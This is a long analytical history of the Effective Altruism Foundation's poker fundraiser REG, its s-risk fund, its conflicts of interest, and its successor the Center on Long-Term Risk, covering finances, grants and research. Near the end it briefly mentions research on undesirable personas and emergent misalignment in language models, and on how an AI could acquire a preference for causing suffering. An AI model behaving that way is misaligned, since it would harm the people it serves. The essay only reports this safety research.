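The 2017 figures seem to conflict because they cover different dates and activities. EAF first reported just over $1 million through REG, while another matching challenge was still open. MIRI announced that Smith and the two Crowleys had offered to match up to $1 million in gifts to ten organisations in that challenge. EA Funds later reported REG's total for the full year as $4.3 million. EAF had expected the challenge to triple the early figure at most, so either the challenge raised more than expected or REG received other large gifts late in the year.

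EAF also reported raising around $5 million in 2017, including more than $1 million from its tax-deduction service. In its review of 2018, EAF reported that donations had risen by $977,824 from the year before, which implies a fourth figure for 2017 of about $4.57 million. This figure covers both REG and the tax service, but counts only money that EAF thought donors would not otherwise have given.

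By the end of 2017, EAF had concluded that REG could not grow much further in poker, where additional activity no longer raised much more money. EAF set a target of $2 million for 2018 and cut the staff time it spent on REG. REG then had its best year, with $5,160,435 in counterfactual donations, of which $3,251,377, or 63%, came from the drive.

To reach that number, the Effective Altruism Foundation counted all of the sponsors' $2,718,587, because the sponsors had learned about effective altruism through REG. It counted only about a fifth of the gifts they matched, since the charities had advertised the drive themselves and many people would have given anyway. For gifts of $10,000 or more, staff looked at the donor's history and asked the donor and the charity. If they learned nothing, they credited the drive with 10%.

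The result therefore depends heavily on what the sponsors would have done without REG. If they would have given half their money to equally good charities, the year's total would fall to about $3.8 million, still a very good return on costs of $68,505. EAF also subtracted $150,000 for what its staff could have donated if they had taken highly paid jobs, which left a net of $4,941,930.

About 34% of the $5,160,435, or some $1.75 million, went to longtermist charities. Most longtermist charities work on extinction or on AI safety in general, not on s-risks. MIRI was one recipient, and during December the drive added the Long-Term Future Fund, which is separate from EAF's fund and has broader aims. By July 2019 the EAF Fund had received about $850,000 from donors of every kind (the $800,000 available plus the two grants of 2018). Even if REG had raised all of that in 2018, about half of the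 $1.75 million would have gone to other organisations.

The 34% was also far above EAF's forecast. In early December 2018, EAF expected to raise more than $4 million that year, with around 15%, or roughly $600,000, for long-term causes. This was reasonable because the drive was only a week old and just 17.5% of its opening pool was for long-term organisations. MIRI's success explains part of the difference, but its matched gifts and the matching money together came to only $458,000. The rest must have come from gifts to the two long-term funds or from donations outside the drive. The forecast covered all of EAF's fundraising and the 34% covered only REG's, but the long-term share of everything EAF raised in 2018 was similar, at 32%.

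### Recommending the parent's own research

REG had a conflict of interest, because it advised players on where to give while its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), was looking for money for its own research. In its 2018 recommendations for people who prioritise s-risks, EAF openly listed itself first, ahead of the fund and MIRI. It argued that it was the only organisation dedicated to s-risks, and that research on how to reduce them was more urgent than money for specific projects. But it added that a matched gift to the fund would probably do more good than an ordinary gift to EAF, so it was directing donors away from its own budget during the weeks when poker players were matching donations. EA Funds also found that 99% of REG's money went to independently endorsed charities, so REG probably wasn't steering many players towards its parent.

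The ban on funding EAF's own work prevented the most obvious abuse, but the fund remained close to EAF. Gloor set EAF's research priorities, Tomasik had co-founded FRI and still advised it, and Vollmer helped run EAF, and the three of them decided every grant together. In 2019, 46% of the money went to Pulver, a former employee, and to the Wild Animal Initiative, which had absorbed a project that EAF used to house. The Center on Long-Term Risk discloses both connections and notes that two of the three managers had worked with Pulver. Ties like these are hard to avoid in such a small field, but there was little outside check on them because EAF thought no senior academic could judge how much a proposal would reduce s-risks.

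Readers commenting on the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) launch announcement asked whether poker players understood what the fund was for. One suggested a clearer name, such as "suffering risk fund". EAF replied that it had seriously considered "S-risk Fund" but thought that name would make it harder to raise money from people who knew less about effective altruism, such as poker professionals. The reader then worried that players might donate because they knew people at EAF, not because they prioritised s-risks.

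EAF answered that it always told donors the fund was for reducing suffering in the long-term future. It wrote that donors should not be deceived, but that if they had no settled opinion on a subject like population ethics, a fundraiser could fill in the details with a plausible view that many effective altruists held. The reader accepted that EAF was not misleading anyone.

EAF's answer is fair for technical details, but the weight a donor gives to suffering can decide whether s-risks or extinction should come first. EAF replied that the Long-Term Future Fund also relied on moral assumptions that such donors did not understand and might reject. That is true, but it doesn't give a player with no view on the matter any particular reason to choose EAF's fund.

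## New funders, a new name and independence, 2019 to 2026

By the end of 2019 EAF had committed itself to research on s-risks, and REG no longer fitted its plans well. Raising money for other charities did not directly serve EAF's main priority, and REG was hard to scale, so EAF decided to keep the project going without expanding it.

This looks odd beside REG's results. In 2018 REG raised about $75 for every dollar it spent. If even 5% of that money had gone to s-risk work, the field would have received almost four times what REG cost. But the $75 is an average, and EAF had already found that extra staff time brought in little extra money from poker. The EAF Fund also still had $600,000 it had not managed to give away, so it was not short of money.

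EAF expected REG to do almost as well in 2019 as in 2018, but it probably didn't. Wikipedia's *Igor Kurganov* gives REG's total by July 2020 as over $14 million, up from the $6.5 million EA Funds reported in late 2018. The Double Up Drive accounts for $3.3 million to $5.4 million of the increase, depending on whether one counts only counterfactual donations or all donations. That leaves roughly $2 million to $4 million for the following year and a half. The same article describes Kurganov as particularly interested in research on existential risks, the field that already received most longtermist money.

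REG has almost certainly stopped operating in its old form, though its former members may still be giving. It seems to have faded out without an announcement. The EA Forum entry on REG, last edited in January 2022, still describes it in the present tense. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, REG's legal home went into formal liquidation on 16 December 2024. The foundation's closing notice does not mention REG and directs supporters to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly FRI. CLR's programmes include no fundraising for other charities.

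### Open Philanthropy's grant and the communication guidelines

In 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years for research, general operations and grantmaking. Spread evenly, the grant came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's $994,000 budget for 2020.

The grant came while EAF was trying to improve relations with longtermists who worked mainly on preventing extinction. The two groups had collaborated little before 2018, although both worried about AI, and EAF thought its research had received less attention as a result. After asking other effective altruists for feedback, it had cut back on public advocacy for its moral views. In 2019 it also worked with Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for effective altruism, on guidelines for writing about the far future. EAF and Beckstead each produced a set.

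Beckstead's guidelines recommended mentioning beliefs and priorities that matter to people concerned with s-risks, such as s-risks themselves and "flawed futures", in which humanity survives but much goes wrong. EAF's guidelines encouraged authors with pessimistic views of the future to acknowledge moral uncertainty, include some of the best arguments against their own position, and concentrate on practical questions where possible. Someone who decides that the future will contain more suffering than happiness might conclude that destroying the world would be good, so EAF wanted anyone persuaded by its writing to reject violence and cooperate with people who disagreed.

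Simon Knutsson, a philosopher with suffering-focused views, criticised the arrangement in 2019. When EAF described the guidelines in its plans for the next year, a reader argued that the exchange was uneven. People who give happiness and suffering equal weight already think astronomical suffering would be a disaster, so they give up little by mentioning it. But suffering-focused authors had to present the case against their own values, and Beckstead's guidelines did not list suffering-focused ethics as an example of a belief worth mentioning. The reader accepted that the exchange might help s-risk research find staff and donors, but said that anyone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics could see it as a loss, and that perhaps a separate organisation should do that work.

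EAF replied that the requests in the two documents were fairly similar, that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that most of the feedback had been positive. It promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020. It admitted that it should have consulted people more systematically and published the full texts sooner.

The reader seems right that the concessions were unequal, since one side agreed to mention a risk and the other agreed to qualify its values. EAF's reply works better as a defence of the research, because a person can want to prevent threats between AI systems without having unusual views about suffering. The two sides also had unequal amounts of money. EAF expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. It therefore had a financial reason to compromise that Beckstead did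 not.

### London and a name without "suffering"

EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London in 2019. It hoped to attract and keep researchers more easily and to work with other groups in London and Oxford. The move raised costs, because EAF lost its free office space and London is expensive. The 2020 budget was about $134,000 for each of 7.4 full-time posts.

The new name followed on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that staff and outsiders had found its old name, "Foundational Research Institute", confusing and too grand for such a small group. British law also protects the word "institute", and the word suggested that the group mainly wrote academic papers, when it also made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice. The group also dropped the EAF brand, except in the names of its legal entities. It had chosen that brand for its work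 coordinating effective altruists in the German-speaking countries, which it no longer did, and people in Britain could easily confuse the name with that of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The staff began with more than 600 ideas for the name and chose one that does not mention suffering, because they had found that academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. They put the aim of reducing suffering in the tagline and mission statement instead, and thought "risk" would still suggest preventing bad outcomes. EAF had rejected the name "S-risk Fund" in 2018 for a similar reason, though its concern then was with an audience of poker players.

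### A British charity funded by foundations

CLR registered as a charity in England and Wales on 7 July 2021 and took over the research from EAF at the end of that year. Many of the people stayed the same. According to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, the five trustees include Max Daniel, Tobias Baumann and Jonas Vollmer, who had all worked for EAF or FRI. EAF continued to receive donations for CLR and pay some of its grants until 2024. When EAF closed, it transferred both restricted and unrestricted donations to CLR, according to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024).

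By then CLR had several large funders. The EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* lists over $1.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, by June 2022. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* lists nearly $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, a total that presumably includes the first $1 million. CLR also names as funders Community Foundation Ireland and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that CLR previously advised on grantmaking.

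The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a few big funders, but its income was still insecure. In late 2022 it had a sudden shortfall, cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and accepted voluntary pay cuts from staff so that its money would last six months. It set a minimum fundraising goal of $750,000. The following year it received about £1 million more than it spent.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
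| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 |

The 2022 income may include money that EAF handed over with the research. At the end of 2024 CLR had unrestricted reserves of about £2.5 million, slightly more than a year's spending.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received very little of this money directly from individuals. In 2024 it received £2,093,892 in grants and £172,252 in other donations, so grants made up 92% of the total. In 2023 the other donations came to £8,904. Some of the grants may have been individuals' gifts that EAF or another charity passed on, but CLR clearly did not depend on large numbers of small donors.

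CLR was also much larger than FRI had been. FRI's 2018 budget of CHF 318,188 was worth about £245,000 at that year's exchange rate, or roughly £310,000 in 2024 prices. CLR spent between seven and eight times as much in 2024. But FRI shared its parent's operations team, and CLR was paying for an office it was about to leave. Rent and maintenance (£602,134), the charge for restoring the premises (£115,000) and depreciation, much of it on the office (£281,849), together exceeded the £856,649 that CLR spent on staff. Without those three items, CLR's spending was between four and five times FRI's budget, which is probably a better measure of the growth in research.

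### What the fund paid for

The EAF Fund became the CLR Fund. Its grants that began in 2020 and 2021 totaled about $885,000, including later renewals, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's published list. That was more than the $600,000 left over from 2019, part of which the fund had raised through the Double Up Drive, so poker money probably paid for some of these grants.

The largest grant, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan for research under the computer scientist Michael Wellman. Wellman's method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, uses simulations to estimate how well different strategies do against each other, then analyses the results as a game. The fund hoped this would help researchers design and test AI systems that bargain well. Its managers disagreed about the merit of the approach but decided it was worth funding.

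Several other grants paid for education. Johannes Treutlein received $144,579, mostly for a master's degree in computer science, and Caspar Oesterheld received $100,000 during a doctorate. Kaj Sotala received $50,083 for research on models of the mind as a collection of interacting agents. All three had worked with FRI, and together they received a third of the $885,000. The managers disclosed that Treutlein and Sotala were former staff and argued that people they knew were especially cost-effective to fund. They may be right, since checking a stranger's work takes time, but funding acquaintances also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a stranger would have used the money better.

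Some of these investments in people led to more s-risk research. Anthony DiGiovanni received $83,343 for graduate study in statistics and had joined CLR's research team by 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the fund supported in 2018, also went to work at CLR but left for OpenAI in early 2022.

The fund has since become much smaller. CLR reported grants of £128,874 from the fund in 2024, and EAF made a further £9,724 in grants on its advice. After December 2024 the fund made no grants until October 2025. It made three between then and March 2026, worth about $8,000 in total.

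### Old and new research

CLR's main subject is still how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, which FRI had settled on by 2019. In 2024 its researchers worked on commitment races, ways to put surrogate goals into practice, and safe Pareto improvements, a broader idea that includes surrogate goals. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every side does at least as well as it would have otherwise, whatever that outcome would have been.

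The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a paper on this subject by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé among its work for the year. It uses program equilibrium, in which the players' programs can read each other. For example, two AI systems might be able to settle a dispute in either of two efficient ways, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. One settlement gives the first system 7 and the second 3, and the other gives the first 3 and the second 7. If both insist on 7, they fight and get nothing.

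DiGiovanni and colleagues considered programs that can renegotiate. When two such programs see that their demands would lead to a fight, they can switch to an outcome that both prefer. The researchers proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will want its program to be able to do this. Each will then get at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient settlement. In the example that is 3, provided the two sides have some way to reach an outcome that gives them 3 each. The researchers also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more. So the programs may still waste much of what they could have shared, but they avoid the worst result. The method works only if each side can read the other's program and believes that this program will actually run, which could be difficult for rival AI developers to arrange.

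CLR has also continued to study some of FRI's broader questions. In 2024 a researcher named Crawford wrote about whether we should expect the future to be good, the issue on which FRI had disagreed with optimists. A £1,200 grant in March 2026 paid for research on how AI agents might influence each other without contact, which was also the subject of Kokotajlo's 2018 grant.

Experiments on large language models are the biggest change. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began developing tests of how such models reason and behave when they need to cooperate. CLR reported in summer 2025 that its empirical work was about how undesirable personas emerge in language models. A persona is roughly a consistent character that a model adopts, with its own preferences and habits, and CLR wanted to know how training choices affect it. In October 2025 the fund gave $1,300 for related research on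 emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

CLR also later took malice more seriously than Daniel had in 2017. For 2021 it made malevolence its second focus area and planned to investigate how an AI might acquire a preference for causing suffering, which could happen through training even if nobody intended it.

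CLR's other line of work in 2025 was what it called strategic readiness. This seems to be its previously planned project on when measures against s-risks would help and when they would backfire. The question matters especially for surrogate goals, which can do harm if badly calibrated.

Getting research to readers remained difficult. CLR said that most of its conflict researchers' work from 2022 had not reached its intended readers, and in 2024 it still had work that it had not shared. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, said in 2022 that CLR occasionally made small amounts of visible progress and spent effort on "obvious dead-ends", but that he was glad someone was doing the job because nobody else was even trying. He was writing a testimonial for a CLR fundraiser, so his reservations probably deserve more weight than his praise.

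CLR had 17 employees in 2024, possibly including temporary staff such as its ten summer research fellows. Clifton stepped down as executive director around the end of that year to become an adviser and do research, and an internal team took over in February 2025. Mia Taylor served as interim research director for six months, then left at the end of August for Forethought, another research organisation, expecting to do more good there on other longtermist priorities.
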